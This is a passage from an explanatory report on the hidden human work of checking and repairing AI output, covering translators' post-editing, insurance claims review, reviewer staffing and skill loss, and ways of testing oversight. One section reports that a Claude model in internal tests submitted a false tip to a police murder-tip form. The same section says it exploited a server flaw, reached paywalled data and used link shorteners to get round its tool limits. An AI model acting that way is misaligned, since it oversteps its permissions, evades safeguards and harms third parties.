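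The insurer could patch the kitchen problem by sending every burst-pipe refusal to a reviewer. That would help customers within a day, and the insurer might reasonably do it while engineers worked on the missing pages. If the engineers never finished, reviewers would have to keep correcting the same mistake. In a series of workshops, physicians who worked with a new healthcare data platform described having to do similar repetitive corrective tasks, which felt pointless, took time from patients and did not improve the platform. The managers who had commissioned the platform to improve healthcare did not have to do them.

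### Translators as post-editors

Translators have been repairing machine output for longer than workers in most other occupations. Many now start from a machine's draft and correct it, a practice called post-editing. Herzog and her husband did this unpaid when they corrected the leaflet in Normandy.

In *Is post-editing really faster than human translation?* (2024), Silvia Terribile analysed a translation company's records of 90 million words by 879 linguists in 11 language pairs. Post-editing was usually faster than translating from scratch, but not always, and speeds varied greatly. The number of changes a translator made was a poor guide to how long the job took. This would make sense if much of the time goes on checking, since a translator may spend five minutes confirming that a sentence is correct and then leave it unchanged.

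The effect of post-editing on quality depends on the text. In *Post-editing Productivity with Neural Machine Translation*, Läubli, Amrhein and colleagues (2019) found that machine drafts saved professional translators substantial time on financial documents, and that the results were as good as translations made without drafts, or slightly better. In *Creativity in translation*, Ana Guerberof-Arenas and Antonio Toral (2022) compared Catalan and Dutch translations of a short story by Kurt Vonnegut. Reviewers rated the versions made without a machine as the most creative, followed by the post-edited versions and then the raw machine output. The draft seems to have led translators to literal solutions that they might not have chosen themselves. Current systems produce much better drafts than the ones in these experiments, so the size of the gap may have changed. A translator can still be drawn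 towards the draft's solutions, as people were when they saw an AI system's answer before settling on their own.

Translators can earn less from post-editing even when it is faster than translating from scratch, because clients often pay a lower rate per word for it. Suppose a translator earns $50 an hour by translating 500 words at $0.10 each. If the client pays $0.06 a word for post-editing, she must edit about 833 words an hour to earn the same. She might edit 1,000 words an hour with a good draft and earn $60, but only 600 with a bad one and earn $36. She bears the risk of a bad draft, although the client chose to use machine translation. Some clients instead pay according to how much she changes, which is a poor measure of her time according to Terribile's evidence.

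In 2024 the Society of Authors, a British trade union, published a survey of its members and other creators. In it, 43% of translators said generative AI had reduced their income, and 36% said they had already lost work to it. People who had lost work may have been more likely to respond, and the survey did not distinguish lower post-editing rates from the loss of whole commissions.

A post-editor mainly corrects outputs. If the client stores her corrections for reuse or trains the system on them, she may also be repairing the system, usually for no extra pay.

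### The false tip in Philadelphia

The insurer can carry out most of a repair itself, but when an agent acts on somebody else's website, the repair is divided between organisations that may not know of each other's part in it.

On 18 July 2026 Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing example tasks and performing them on randomly selected web pages. One page belonged to a Philadelphia police site that collects tips about unsolved murders. The model filled in the site's form as if it were a witness, writing "I may have information regarding this case" and describing a person it recalled seeing in the area. Its instructions barred it from logging in, opening accounts, giving personal data, buying anything or sending anything destructive. According to ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026), the instructions did not forbid submitting forms.

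Anthropic discovered the false tip on 28 September and told the police on 7 October. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police looked for the tip only after that. They found it in the site's records, labelled as spam, and confirmed that it had never reached investigators. They called the "two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident" unacceptable. Of the 81 days of delay, 72 passed before Anthropic noticed the tip and nine more before it told the police, so the larger failure was in detection.

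Each organisation could do only part of the repair. Anthropic had the record of what its model had done, but the false tip was in a police database. Anthropic also could not control the tip's effects. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes the real-world impact of this and similar cases as minimal, which is fair as far as anyone knows. But the impact was small because the tip had been labelled as spam, not because of Anthropic's precautions. Officials did not explain how it got that label. If a detective had spent a week on the tip, or told the victim's family about a new witness, no later correction could have fully undone that.

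Anthropic could change the system. *Anthropic AI model submits false homicide tip to police website* (CP24, 2026) reports that the company stopped the test process once it had found the tip. According to *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026), the company then cut off live web access for all its internal evaluations and said it was modifying its training.

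Adding "do not submit forms" to the instructions would have been only a patch, because it would not have prevented other behaviour that Anthropic disclosed at the same time. Claude had used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, reached data behind a fee or access token, and used link-shortening services to get round limits in its own page-fetching tool. Anthropic attributes most of these cases to persistence, meaning that the model works around restrictions when it cannot complete a task as given. Cutting off the live web prevents all of them during internal evaluations, though it probably makes those evaluations less realistic. When a customer's agent uses the live web, the repair depends on training and on whatever limits the customer sets.

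Some of the remaining repairs are for the other organisations to make. Anthropic withheld their names partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems, which only they can fix. The police could also make their form harder for a program to submit, but each extra step might deter a frightened witness.

### A passing cost or a lasting one

One view is that all this work is needed only while the technology is immature, and that eventually checkouts will stop raising false alarms, translation drafts will need no editing, and the people who now attend to them will do something else. Jackson and Katzenbach and colleagues hold versions of the opposing view, that repair never ends because the world around a system keeps changing. A claims system that was right last year can be wrong this year if the policy wording changes or builders start using a new kind of pipe.

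A small calculation shows what the two sides disagree about. Suppose the insurer's system has 100 separate faults, and staff fix 10% of the remaining ones each week. If no new faults appear, about one is left after 44 weeks. If changing conditions add two a week, the number levels off at 20, and staff then fix two a week for as long as the system runs. Doubling the speed of repair would halve the backlog to 10 and shorten the time customers spend with a fault, but staff would still have two faults a week to fix because new ones would arrive at the same rate.

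Better systems should reduce that rate in stable tasks. A model that reads the current policy can apply new wording, whereas older software had to be reprogrammed. But organisations also give better systems new things to do. One program was able to send the police a false tip only because it could fill in web forms. New demands on data can have the same effect. At France's cancer registries, ethnographers found that changes under the national AI strategy had increased the manual work of correcting and completing records. The first view is therefore more convincing for a given task, such as reading a plumber's report, than for everything an organisation automates.

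Even if repair is still needed, people may not have to do it. An AI agent could trace the kitchen refusal to the missing pages, write the change, test it on old claims and draft letters to the other 120 customers. Agents already update old scientific programs while people mostly verify the results. Repairing the system may be easier to automate than undoing the effects of its output, because engineers can test a change against known answers. There is no such test for what the insurer owes a family for ten weeks without a kitchen, or for whether RTBF's recommendations were broken when its departments wanted different things from them.

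Better technology also doesn't change the insurer's incentive. An agent could find the 120 customers in minutes for very little money, but the insurer would still be better off not looking for them.

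## Staffing the work: hours, pay and skill

An agent might find the 120 customers, but someone at the insurer still has to decide what the company owes them, and that person may already have a full queue of claims. The insurer has to budget for this work as well as ordinary checks. It also has to give reviewers a reason to be careful and a way to keep up their skills.

### From 50 reviewers to five

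Checking all 10,000 claims takes 2,000 hours a week, or 50 people working 40 hours each. That leaves no time for training, discussing difficult claims or answering questions about old ones. If these take ten hours of each person's week, the insurer needs 67 people and each check costs $20 instead of $15. The weekly gain from full review falls from $138,000 to $88,000.

Those ten hours are also a reserve. Suppose a storm brings 5,000 extra claims, which take 1,000 hours to check. A team of 67 reviewers could clear them in about a week and a half by postponing training and meetings. A team of 50 with no spare time would have a backlog until claims fell below their usual number, and would probably start to rush.

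Now suppose the system improves until only 0.5% of its decisions are wrong, and the insurer checks a random tenth of all decisions. Five people working a total of 200 hours a week can do this. Each sees about one wrong decision a week, compared with eight when the error rate was 4%.

The insurer would keep these five people mainly to estimate the error rate and to have somebody who could take over if the system failed, since their corrections alone would not justify their cost. They could not take over for long, because if deciding a claim by hand takes 30 minutes, 10,000 claims a week would need 125 people, and five would get through 400. A plan for stopping the system therefore has to name the other people who would decide claims and specify which claims could wait.

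### What workers report

The insurer's figure of 12 minutes is invented, and there is little good evidence on how long such work takes. Glean's *The hidden work of making AI usable* reports a survey of 6,000 people in the US, Britain and Australia who work mainly on computers. Respondents estimated that AI saved them 11 hours a week and that they spent 6.4 hours making it usable. Those 6.4 hours included 2.3 supplying context, such as explaining which of several forecasts was final, 2.2 supervising outputs and 1.7 fixing mistakes.

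Glean concludes that workers lose more than half of the time they save. That is true only if they didn't subtract the 6.4 hours when they estimated the saving, and some may already have deducted time spent on corrections. The survey also has no baseline for how much checking people did before AI. A manager who spends four hours a week checking AI drafts may once have spent three checking a junior colleague's, in which case AI has added only one hour. Glean sells a workplace AI platform, so it has a commercial interest in persuading employers that AI needs better access to their information.

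Supplying context is closer to briefing a colleague than to checking. Excluding it, the other two activities take 3.9 hours, or 35% of the time saved. In *Stop Chasing AI Speed*, the workplace psychologist Pavese reports a similar finding from her employer, the software company Workday, that rework takes up about 37% of the time AI saves. But the two surveys differ on how much time AI saves. Workday estimates the time lost to rework at 1.5 weeks a year for a highly engaged employee. If that means 60 hours, the employee saves about 160 hours a year, or three to four a week, about a third of what Glean's respondents reported.

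Counting hours also misses how tiring the work is. Boston Consulting Group surveyed 1,488 full-time US workers (Rogelberg, *‘AI brain fry’ is real*, 2026). Work that required close oversight of AI, such as reading and interpreting a model's text, was associated with 14% more mental effort, 12% more mental fatigue and 19% more information overload. Among workers who reported "brain fry", or mental fog from using AI, 34% intended to leave their employer, compared with 25% of the others. People with demanding jobs may both oversee more AI and feel more tired, so the survey can't show that oversight caused the fatigue.

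Researchers from Berkeley spent eight months studying one 200-person US technology company. They found that AI tools increased employees' workloads and burnout and weakened the boundary between work and the rest of life. A single company may not be typical, but both studies are reasons for the insurer not to schedule 40 twelve-minute checks a day just because they fit into eight hours.

### What trials and work records show

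Workers can badly misjudge how much time AI saves them. In early 2025 METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, ran a trial with 16 experienced open-source developers, randomly choosing which of their tasks they could use AI for. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, but the developers believed it had made them 20% faster. One of the researchers told Fortune that most of them had to spend a lot of time cleaning up the AI's code to fit their projects.

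That trial is now mainly of historical interest. METR (2026) began another in August 2025 with 57 developers, ten of them from the original group. With AI, tasks took 18% less time for the returning developers and 4% less for the new ones, though both results are consistent with no effect. METR thinks these figures probably understate the benefit. Some 30% to 50% of the developers had withheld tasks they did not want to do without AI, and one finished none of the tasks assigned to be done without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably affected who took part.

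METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April. Their median estimates were that AI made them three times as fast but made their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on the question. The two can differ because people use AI for extra tasks that were not worth doing before, such as building a dashboard of little use. METR's own staff, who knew about the 2025 trial, gave lower estimates of value than any other group.

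METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) avoids the problem of people refusing to work without AI by giving every participant an AI model. Participants with Anthropic's Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours of active work to match what others achieved in eight hours with the older Opus 4.6. This is a large improvement in a short time, but the study does not show how working with either model compares with working unaided.

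None of these results separates the time spent checking from the rest of the job. Work records are better for separating the two. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, analysed about 300 million logged events, such as code changes and meetings, at 718 companies, comparing those that adopted AI coding agents early with those that adopted them later or not at all. With agents, developers submitted 23% more code changes for review. Reviews took longer and drew more comments, and a larger share of changes needed revision. The companies did not complete significantly more work, and the data rule out an increase of more than 12%.

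Early adopters may have differed from the rest in other ways, though Chen and Stratton argue that the time companies take to approve new software varies for reasons unrelated to their growth. The result means that review hours have to rise with output. A team that spends 100 hours a week on review would need 123 to handle 23% more submissions, and about 135 if each review also took 10% longer.

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, also found that gains shrink between writing code and releasing a product. According to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity*, AI tools raised developers' coding activity by up to 180%, but the number of projects by only 50% and releases by 30%. The researchers attribute this to human bottlenecks and estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort, which means that extra AI is a poor replacement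 for missing human effort.

A textbook production function shows how strong a limit this is. With that elasticity and equal weight on AI (A) and human effort (H),

output = (½A⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

If A rises by 180% and H stays the same, output rises by only 24%. Even unlimited AI would raise it by 26%. The equal weights are illustrative and do not come from the study. The researchers also expect AI to take over some of the human steps, which would change the limit.

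### Who bears the cost

Automation that saves one employee time can create extra work for another. In *‘Like drinking from a firehose’*, Tate and Yang describe how AI has reversed the division of work on documents such as reports. The drafter used to do about 80% of the work, and an expert reviewer did the rest. Now the reviewer does more than 80%.

These rough shares come from academics who held an industry panel on the subject, and they don't show whether total hours have fallen. Suppose a report used to take eight hours to draft and two to review, and now takes half an hour to draft and four hours to review. The organisation saves 5.5 hours per report, but the reviewer spends twice as long on each one. If her manager sees only the saving and asks for twice as many reports, she has four times as much reviewing to do as before.

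Unchecked AI output may also create work for people outside the organisation that produced it. *AI Debt* (2026) compares this output to technical debt, the future repair work that programmers create when they take shortcuts. Often someone other than the person who took the shortcut has to do the repairs. Judges, for example, have to look up invented cases, and teachers have to work out whether a student understood an essay. The article develops the concept but does not measure how much work is shifted in this way.

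Organisations sometimes have to pay for errors in their own work. Fahn and Li recount in an essay for managers that Deloitte Australia agreed in October 2025 to refund part of its fee for a 237-page government report. The report contained apparent AI errors, including references to papers that did not exist. The refund went to the client, but other readers may also have spent time searching for those papers.

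Junior staff may do more than their share of the checking. In Workday's research, people aged 25 to 34 made up 46% of the employees who did the most verification and correction. Pavese calls this disproportionate, but that depends on what share of those surveyed were that age. Tate and Yang instead describe overloaded experts whose employers are dismissing junior staff or not hiring them. They warn that when an exhausted expert resigns, a less experienced replacement may approve AI output more readily.

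Organisations can also buy this kind of work from contractors. In 2023 Billy Perrigo reported in *TIME* that OpenAI had signed three contracts in late 2021 to pay the outsourcing company Sama $12.50 an hour for people in Kenya to label passages of text, many describing violence and sexual abuse. OpenAI used the labels to train a filter. The workers took home between $1.32 and $2 an hour. These figures do not establish what such workers usually earn today, but they show that workers can receive a small share of what the client pays.

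A cheaper check can also be worse value for the insurer. Suppose a contractor charges $6 a claim instead of $15, but its staff have only five minutes for each claim and cannot telephone customers or plumbers. If they catch 30% of wrong decisions instead of 60%, and still wrongly change 1% of right ones, then at a 4% error rate each check prevents $24.00 of loss on average and causes $19.20. After the fee, the insurer loses $1.20 a claim, compared with a gain of $13.80 when its own reviewers did the work.

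### Paying for careful work

Even well-paid reviewers may have little reason to be careful if their employer cannot tell careful reviewing from careless reviewing. Fahn, Li and Sun (2026) argue in *Toward a Bad Job Economy* that AI can make this problem worse. In their model, the employer sees results but not the effort behind them.

1. Careful work always produces a good result. Careless work does so only with probability q.
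2. The employer pays a wage for a good result and nothing for a bad one, since it cannot make the worker pay for a failure.
3. The worker takes care only if the wage is at least (effort cost of care − effort cost of carelessness) ÷ (1 − q).
4. AI reduces the effort of producing something passable by more than it reduces the effort of doing the job well. The gap in step 3 widens, so the employer has to pay more for care.
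5. If care becomes too expensive, the employer offers a worse-paid job that asks only for passable work.

Suppose a successful day's work is worth $400 to the employer, careless work succeeds 80% of the time, and the worker could be $30 a day better off in another job, after allowing for her effort there. The effort costs in the table are the amounts of money that would just compensate her for a day's effort.

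| | Before AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Effort cost of a careful day | $60 | $55 |
| Effort cost of a careless day | $40 | $15 |
| Wage needed for careful work | $100 | $200 |
| Employer's profit if it pays for care | $300 | $200 |
| Employer's profit if it accepts carelessness | $250 | $275 |

Before AI, the employer pays for care. With AI, accepting carelessness is more profitable than paying for care, but the employer's profit still falls from $300 to $275. The worker's gain, after accounting for her effort, falls from $40 to $30. The employer and the worker are both worse off, even though AI has made the work easier. The employer may be unable to prevent this by rejecting AI, because workers can start using it on their own.

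The result depends on step 4. Fahn and colleagues support that step with evidence that AI has helped weaker workers most, in tasks such as writing and customer support. But some tools make careful work easier. If a tool that gathered every relevant page and clause cut the cost of a careful day to $30 instead of $55, the necessary wage would be $75. The employer's profit would rise to $325 and the worker's gain to $45. An insurer should therefore choose tools that help reviewers find evidence over tools that write their conclusions.

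*Collaborating with GenAI* (2025) presents a bleaker model, in which team members can stop making any effort when generative AI is available, even if the AI contributes almost nothing. Both models leave out professional pride as a reason for extra care, and many reviewers would not want to refuse a family's claim without reading it. Yet 41% of the workers in Glean's survey said they sometimes deliver AI-generated work they could not explain, and 12% said they knowingly deliver output they believe is wrong.

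Fahn and Li think employers should reward people for finding errors, because a prevented mistake is much harder for employers to see than a new document. They suggest promoting staff who catch subtle errors or challenge plausible but wrong conclusions. This makes sense where errors are common, as long as the employer also counts correct outputs that staff wrongly change. Otherwise a reviewer could earn more just by objecting more often.

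A bonus for finding errors works less well when errors are rare. At a 0.5% error rate, a reviewer who checks 200 claims a week and catches 60% of the wrong ones would find none in about 55% of weeks, so a weekly bonus would mostly reward luck. The insurer could judge her over a longer period, or seed errors to give her more to find.

Glean found that 74% of AI users admitted to at least one lapse at organisations that measured only productivity, compared with 64% at those that also measured quality. This is modest evidence that measuring quality helps, because the lapses include using unapproved tools as well as failing to check outputs, and organisations that measure quality probably differ in other ways. In an article on the ethics of poor AI-generated work, de Fine Licht (2026) favours changing the organisation and supporting workers over punishing them, and would reserve sanctions for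 high-stakes settings and repeated, deliberate offloading. Giving fewer claims to a reviewer who has 2.4 minutes for each would help her more than a warning would.

### How people lose the skill to check

A reviewer with enough time and a good reason to be careful can still lack the skill to recognise a wrong claim. Bainbridge pointed out that operators' skills fade when a machine does the work. Automation can also stop new people from learning those skills.

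#### The missing junior loop

Junior claims handlers used to learn by deciding simple claims while an experienced colleague corrected them. Their work was useful from the start, and it helped pay for the training. If a system decides simple claims for almost nothing, the insurer has little immediate reason to employ juniors, and eventually it runs out of people who can become senior reviewers. Catalini and colleagues call this the missing junior loop and express it as an equation:

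yearly change in skill = δ × study^γ × (routine work + σ × simulated practice)^(1−γ) − d × existing skill

Here δ is how fast people learn, γ is the importance of study relative to practice, and d is the rate at which skill fades. The fidelity of simulated practice, σ, runs from 0 to 1, where 1 means an hour of simulation teaches as much as an hour of real work. Study and practice multiply each other, so extra study cannot fully make up for a lack of practice.

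Suppose γ is 0.5 and automation removes 90% of routine work. If nothing replaces that work, skill eventually settles at about 32% of its old level. If people spend half of the original hours on simulated practice that is half as good as real work, skill settles at about 59%. The decline can be slow enough to miss. If 10% of skill fades each year, people without simulated practice still have about 73% of their old skill after five years.

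The equation leaves out what people learn by checking. Reviewers can learn this way if they find out which of their decisions were wrong, as participants in the programming experiment with silent defects seem to have done. The missing junior loop is therefore more dangerous where nobody tells reviewers about their mistakes.

Whether employers are already hiring fewer juniors because of AI is also uncertain. Catalini and colleagues cite a structural decline in demand for entry-level workers in occupations exposed to AI. But for software jobs, Margondai and colleagues point to other possible explanations, including higher interest rates, a correction after overhiring, and changes to the tax code.

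If one of the insurer's five reviewers leaves each year and a replacement takes two years to train, the insurer needs two trainees at any time. They add 40% to the team, and a manager who looks only at this year's claims will be tempted to cut them.

#### The codifier's curse

When experienced reviewers correct an output, the organisation can record the correction and use it to train the next version of the system. Catalini and colleagues call this the codifier's curse, because experts help to automate their own work by doing it well. An expert could refuse to provide corrections, but someone with similar knowledge would probably accept the pay. Each expert therefore does better by taking part, even if experts as a group would do better by refusing.

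At the original error rate of 4%, the insurer's reviewers correct 240 wrong decisions a week. If those corrections eventually helped to reduce the rate to 0.5%, the reviewers would have helped to shrink their team from 50 people to five. Customers would benefit, since far fewer would have to fight a wrong refusal. The reviewers might reasonably ask for a share of the savings, or for other jobs at the insurer, before agreeing to train the system.

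The system also learns the reviewers' skill imperfectly. They change 96 right decisions to wrong ones each week, which is about 29% of their changes. A system that learned from all their changes would learn these mistakes too, unless somebody confirmed the changes first. New policy wording and unusual claims would also keep raising questions that past corrections do not answer.

#### Evidence from colonoscopies

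The best-known field evidence of skill loss from AI comes from doctors who look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancer. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) examined colonoscopies that experienced doctors performed without AI, before and after their hospitals introduced it for routine use. The share of these colonoscopies in which doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%.

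Margondai and colleagues set out several objections. The patients before and after differed in ways that affect how many adenomas doctors find. The study did not report how long doctors spent examining the bowel as they withdrew the camera. It covered only 19 doctors, and neither the number of adenomas per colonoscopy nor the detection of advanced growths fell significantly, though both probably would have if the doctors had lost skill. An earlier randomised trial of similar AI had found no improvement in detection, so it is less clear that doctors had come to depend on useful help.

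The doctors may also have kept their skill but looked less carefully without AI. That would hurt patients just as much, but extra training might not fix it. A stronger study would randomly assign doctors to work with or without AI, then test them all without it on similar patients and record how long they looked. For now, the fall gives hospitals a reason to monitor how doctors perform without AI, but it doesn't prove that AI makes them less skilled.

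#### Evidence from cockpits and calculators

Research on pilots gives a clearer idea of which skills fade. Casner and colleagues (2014) had 16 airline pilots fly a Boeing 747 simulator with different amounts of automation. The pilots' ability to handle the controls was mostly intact, even if they rarely practised. They had more trouble keeping track of the aircraft's position, deciding what to do next and recognising failed instruments. Their thoughts also wandered more when automation left them less to do. By analogy, a claims reviewer might still write excellent letters after years with the system but no longer notice when a report is missing a page.

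Research on calculators suggests the opposite. Hembree and Dessart (1986) combined 79 studies of pupils, Ellington (2003) combined 54, and both found that calculators generally improved pupils' mathematical skills. However, Hembree and Dessart found signs of harm from sustained use in the fourth year of US schooling, when pupils are about nine. Ellington found clear gains when pupils could also use calculators in the test, but mixed results and no general harm when they could not.

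Findings about calculators apply only partly to AI. A pupil with a calculator still has to decide what to calculate, whereas a claims system also decides which facts matter and what follows from them. Pupils usually learned arithmetic by hand in the same lessons, too. The calculator studies therefore make a general loss of skill seem less likely when people keep practising, but they provide little evidence about new reviewers who have never decided a claim.

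### Ways to keep the skill

The insurer needs reviewers who can recognise a misleading report, know what a normal file contains and can decide a claim when the system is off. It does not need to preserve every old skill. If a program reliably adds up repair bills, for example, it doesn't matter if reviewers get slower at doing so by hand. The table compares ways to spend two hours a week on each reviewer's skills, assuming that deciding a claim by hand takes 30 minutes.

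| Method | What a reviewer does in two hours | Advantage | Disadvantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduled unaided practice | Decides four real claims from scratch | She practises the whole job, and the insurer can compare her decisions with the system's | She will rarely meet an unusual fault |
| Simulated cases | Checks ten old or invented claims, five of them wrong | She sees five times as many errors as in her normal week, and learns the answers at once | She knows it is practice, and the cases go out of date |
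| Work beside an expert | Discusses a few difficult claims with a senior colleague | She learns what the expert looks for and ignores | It takes two people's time, and needs an expert |

Margondai and colleagues recommend scheduled practice without AI, modelled on pilots' recurrent training in manual flying. Catalini and colleagues have more confidence in simulation, and expect AI to create personalised practice that is far more efficient than ordinary on-the-job training. But in their equation, an hour of simulated practice never counts for more than an hour of routine work. This probably undervalues simulation for rare errors, because a reviewer might wait a year to see a certain kind of fault in real claims but see it three times in an afternoon of simulated ones.

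A reviewer who practises on simulated claims, half of which are wrong, may become too ready to object to real ones, of which one in 200 is wrong. The insurer should tell her how the rates differ and include some sessions with few errors or none. Unaided practice better tests whether she can decide a claim without a suggestion, so a sensible programme would include both simulation and unaided practice. New reviewers have no earlier skill to maintain, so they should probably spend their first months deciding claims by hand beside an expert. Nobody has yet compared these methods for people who review AI decisions on insurance claims.

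The cost is easy to justify when errors are common. Two hours a week for 50 reviewers costs $7,500. At a 4% error rate, each percentage point added to the reviewers' catch rate prevents $8,000 of loss a week, so the practice pays for itself if it raises the catch rate from 60% to 61%.

Practice for the five reviewers who remain at a 0.5% error rate costs $750 a week. Each percentage point it adds to their catch rate prevents $100 of loss a week, so it would have to add 7.5 points to pay for itself through ordinary checks. The stronger reason to spend the money is that the system may one day get much worse. A fault that took the error rate back to 4% would cause about $140,000 of extra losses every working day. A year of practice for the whole team costs $39,000, so it would be worth the money if it helped them notice one such fault a day sooner every three years.

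## Testing whether oversight works

The insurer has so far assumed that its reviewers catch 60% of wrong decisions and wrongly change 1% of right ones. Whether review is worth paying for depends on those two figures. Dhanorkar and colleagues point out that most experiments on oversight use artificial checking tasks and proxy measures, so the insurer can't take the figures from published research and has to test its own reviewers.

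*Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) defines effective oversight as oversight that "reduces occurrence and severity of harms". By that definition, the insurer needs to know how many wrong decisions reach customers with its reviewers in place and how many would without them.

### Figures that mislead

It is easier to report that a person is present, how many outputs people reviewed, and how many they approved or overrode.

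Having a human reviewer is weak evidence that oversight works if the reviewer has no time or authority. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) suggests checking past cases to see whether reviewers could have changed the outcome. The number of outputs reviewed is no better a guide, since the insurer's reviewers left fewer wrong decisions when they checked only the riskiest claims than when they checked them all.

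The approval rate and the override rate carry the same information, since reviewers override whatever they don't approve. The table shows four possible outcomes for a week of 10,000 claims.

| Reviewers | Override rate | Wrong decisions corrected | Right decisions changed | Wrong decisions before and after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful, system wrong in 4% of claims | 3.4% | 240 | 96 | 400 → 256 |
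| Objecting at random, system wrong in 4% | 3.4% | 13 | 323 | 400 → 710 |
| Opening two files in five, system wrong in 4% | 1.3% | 96 | 38 | 400 → 342 |
| Careful, system wrong in 0.5% | 1.3% | 30 | about 100 | 50 → about 120 |

A manager who saw only the 1.3% could not tell whether the system was good or the reviewers were inattentive. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, proposes comparing the override rate with the system's measured error rate, and argues that someone who never overrides a system with known errors is not reviewing. This comparison would expose a reviewer who approves everything, but the reviewers who object at random would pass, because their 3.4% override rate is close to the system's 4% error rate.

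*Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) warns that a high correction rate does not necessarily mean oversight is good, and recommends reviewing individual cases alongside the figures. The insurer could ask a senior colleague to judge a sample of overridden claims without telling her which decision was the system's. She would agree with about 71% of the careful reviewers' changes in the first row and 4% of the random changes. This check would not reveal the errors that reviewers had approved.

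### Seeded errors

The insurer can find out what reviewers miss by giving them decisions it already knows are wrong. Suppose it mixes 50 such decisions from old cases into one team's queue and blocks the resulting letters and payments from reaching customers. If the team catches 30, its catch rate is 60%.

Fifty is a small sample, so chance could have moved the result a lot. The 95% confidence interval is 0.6 ± 1.96 × √(0.6 × 0.4 ÷ 50), or roughly 46% to 74%.

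The team also found 90 real errors in the same period. If it catches real errors at the same rate as seeded ones, there were about 150 (90 ÷ 0.6), and it missed about 60. Given the range for the catch rate, the total could be from 122 to 194. At $15 a check, the test costs $750.

The result also depends on where the insurer puts the seeds. If reviewers read only the 2,000 riskiest claims, which contain 300 of the 400 errors, the insurer will measure their 60% catch rate by putting seeds in their queue. It will measure 45% if it spreads seeds that resemble the real errors across all 10,000 claims, because a quarter of those seeds will never reach a reviewer.

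*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha et al., 2026) recommends the wider test for companies whose AI agents do research. Testers would plant flaws throughout the agents' work, such as a code change with a hidden way into the system, and count how many got past both the automated monitors and the human reviewers. Testers have already tried this on some companies' monitors, but nobody has published a comparable test of the reviewers.

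#### False weapons in real luggage

Airports have much more experience with seeded errors. Their X-ray machines can insert a stored image of a gun, knife or bomb into the image of a passenger's bag. If the screener presses a button to report a threat, the machine immediately shows whether the threat was one of these inserted images. If it was, she examines the bag again with the inserted image removed.

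In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed 1.2 million of these false threats, which 728 screeners at a European airport saw over four years. The airport also sent people through security with real prohibited items. In 1,184 of these covert tests, screeners found 79% of the items, a lower rate than for the false images.

Scores on false images therefore overstate how many real weapons screeners would find, but they help identify the better screeners. A screener whose score on false images was one standard deviation higher had about 1.5 times the odds of passing a covert test. For someone with an average record, that would mean finding about 85% of real items instead of 79%.

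One reason for the gap may be that some of the false images look fake. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, had 51 screeners rate how realistic 600 of these images were. About 34% contained a visible flaw or an unrealistic scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The share was 65% for images that placed the weapon among loose items in a tray, but only 8% for those that placed it in a bag.

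Screeners could raise their scores by learning to spot these flaws, without getting any better at finding weapons. They have a reason to, because at many airports those who fall below a minimum score must retrain and pass a test before they return to work. Scores at the airport in Buser and colleagues' study rose over the four years, but the researchers could not tell how much of the rise came from skill and how much from familiarity with the images.

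The study has three more lessons for the insurer.

- **Individual scores need many seeds.** It took roughly 100 false images per screener to get a score reliable enough for a first indication, and on average 214 for one reliable enough to justify consequences such as retraining. False threats appeared in 2.9% of images. At that rate, a claims reviewer who checks 200 claims a week would meet about six seeds, and would need 17 weeks to reach 100. A monthly ranking of reviewers would mostly reflect luck.
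- **Seeded errors measure only half of the job.** The airport had no usable figures on false alarms, because screeners also reject bags for ordinary reasons such as large bottles of liquid. A screener who reported every bag would have had a perfect score. The insurer must also check how many right decisions its reviewers change.
- **Seeding affects attention.** At a 0.5% error rate, a reviewer with six seeds a week would see six times as many false errors as real ones. This may keep her alert, which is one reason airports do it, but her catch rate could fall if the seeding stopped.

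The insurer can make its seeds more realistic by using real mistakes with their original files, such as the kitchen refusal and the first page of the plumber's report. But it can only reuse mistakes that somebody has already found, and these may be the ones that are easier to find.

Ghanem proposes measuring this problem by dividing the reviewers' miss rate on the system's own errors by their miss rate on errors from elsewhere. If reviewers miss 40% of seeded errors, but a careful audit of a random sample finds that they miss 55% of the system's real errors, the ratio is about 1.4. If they found 90 real errors, the estimated total is then 200, not the 150 estimated from the seeded errors. Ghanem also recommends changing the test cases regularly and keeping them secret, since people can prepare for cases they have seen.

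### Two independent reviewers

The insurer can also estimate the number of missed errors without planting any. Ecologists similarly estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking some and seeing how many marked ones turn up in a second catch.

Suppose two reviewers, Anna and Ben, check the same claims without seeing each other's work. Anna finds 60 errors and Ben finds 50, including 30 that Anna also found.

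1. Ben found 30 of Anna's 60 errors, which suggests that he catches half of all errors.
2. He found 50 altogether, so there were about 100. The general formula is Anna's total × Ben's total ÷ the number in common, or 60 × 50 ÷ 30.
3. Together they found 80 different errors (60 + 50 − 30), so they missed about 20.

With numbers this small, chance alone gives the estimate a 95% range of roughly 84 to 116. Someone must also confirm each error before it is counted, because the estimate would be too high if, for example, ten of Anna's 60 were mistaken objections.

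A more serious problem is that the first step treats the errors Anna found as typical of all the errors. If another 50 claims were wrong because of a page that neither reviewer received, neither would find those errors. The three counts and the estimate of 100 would stay the same, but the true total would be 150, and the reviewers would have found 53% of the errors instead of 80%.

The estimate is also too low if some errors are merely harder for both reviewers. Ghanem, drawing on older research into software failures, expresses this as

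chance that both miss an error = (Anna's average miss rate × Ben's average miss rate) + covariance

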